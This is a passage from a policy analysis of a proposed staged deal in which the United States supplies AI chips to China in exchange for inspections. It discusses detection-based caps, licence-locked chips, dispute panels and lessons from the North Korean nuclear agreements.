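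Larger batches depend on faster detection. If inspectors showed in practice tests that they would notice a forbidden run within a week, the total could rise to about 410,000 chips, which is above the 365,000 the schedule reaches after the third yearly batch. If detection still took 30 days, the whole third stage could add only about 31,000 chips. The United States should therefore promise a formula rather than a fixed number, so that China gains more chips by allowing better checks. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) suggests another ceiling that would keep America ahead in total computing power, and the United States could apply whichever ceiling was lower.

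The exposure formula covers only secret breaches. After the third yearly batch, China would own 315,000 supplied chips and could use them for years while openly breaking the cap. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, sketched a chip with a security module that stops the chip from working without a current operating licence. Sold chips of this kind would be almost as easy to withdraw as rented ones, but they would face the same technical and political obstacles as other off-switches. Until both governments accept them, the United States could reduce the risk of open defiance by supplying part of each batch as rented access.

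The rewards are also small. The estimates cited earlier put China's rented computing power at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so the first stage would restore only a twentieth of what the November rule may take away. China might reasonably refuse to map its data centres for that. If both the cap and the accepted risk were 10^27 FLOP, every quantity could be ten times as large, and the first stage would restore half of the rentals. A stricter cap therefore reduces how much relief the United States can safely offer.

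The schedule limits only the risk that American relief adds. China already has chips equal to about 3 million H100s on its own territory, and inspectors would not monitor how those chips are used until the third stage.

China would need a small penalty it could impose on the United States, which Iran lacked in 2018. If the United States missed a deadline, China's next step would move back by the same number of days. After 90 days China could suspend new inspections, but cameras already in place would keep running. A panel of one American, one Chinese and one third-country member would decide whether a breach had occurred.

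### How the schedule would handle past failures

The chips could arrive late. North Korea waited eight years for reactors that never came. Unlike the reactors, the chips already exist, and the licences in this schedule have deadlines, but the Commerce Department may not meet those deadlines. The Wire China reported in 2025 that approvals had stalled, with tens of thousands of applications waiting. To prevent delays, Commerce could approve the full quantity of chips for each stage in advance and release them when the inspectors report.

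A change of president is harder to guard against. If the schedule started in March 2027 and met every deadline, the first large batch would arrive in late 2028 and the other two under a new administration. Congress could intervene even sooner. MacCarthy reports that the Senate version of the annual defence bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. If the act became law, Trump could not promise any batch on his own authority. A deal would be safer if Congress approved the whole schedule at the start.

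Even the fourth stage could not bind a later government. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, argues that Commerce can already write rules that set conditions for when a restriction applies. Such a rule would make continued sales the default while China complied, so a president who wanted to stop them would have to act. This would make reneging politically harder, but only modestly, because a new rule could replace it.

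**Undeclared activity.** The schedule would probably expose a very large undeclared site. It would be much less likely to expose a site with a few thousand chips, or Huawei chips that went straight from the factory to a secret building. Inspectors would not enter the factories until the fourth stage, at least four years after the start. The United States could ask for factory access earlier, but China would want far more than 15,000 chips in return.

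In 2002 the United States responded to evidence of North Korean enrichment by ending the oil deliveries, and North Korea then ended its plutonium freeze. Under this schedule, the discovery of a hidden site would first lead to a request for a visit and a cut in the rental quota, while inspections elsewhere continued. If the site were large enough to exceed the cap, that response would be too mild, and the United States would have to stop all deliveries.

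A small outside dispute can hold up a much larger deal, as the $25 million frozen at Banco Delta Asia did with the North Korean nuclear deal. The nearest equivalent for chips is the scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the November rule as an attempt to calm the public outcry. If the schedule had been in force, the same outcry might have led the US to cancel the first rental licences, although China had done nothing to break the deal.

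A promise to consult for 30 days before imposing any measure that affects the scheduled relief would help a little. China's Commerce Ministry called for settling disputes through consultation when it protested against the rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The promise would also have to cover Chinese restrictions on minerals. But neither government would let it prevent them from acting in a serious crisis, for example over Taiwan. If the deal ended that way, the small early stages would at least keep the losses low.

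In 2008 the United States tried to negotiate written verification rules with North Korea after delivering nearly all its rewards. In the chip trade, China would instead have to sign the rules for every stage, including visits to undeclared sites, before it received any rented chips. That would make the first agreement much harder to reach, and the negotiations could fail over inspections not due for years. The two governments might therefore settle the rules for the first three stages and leave the factories for later, provided that the largest yearly batches of chips also waited until they had agreed on factory access.
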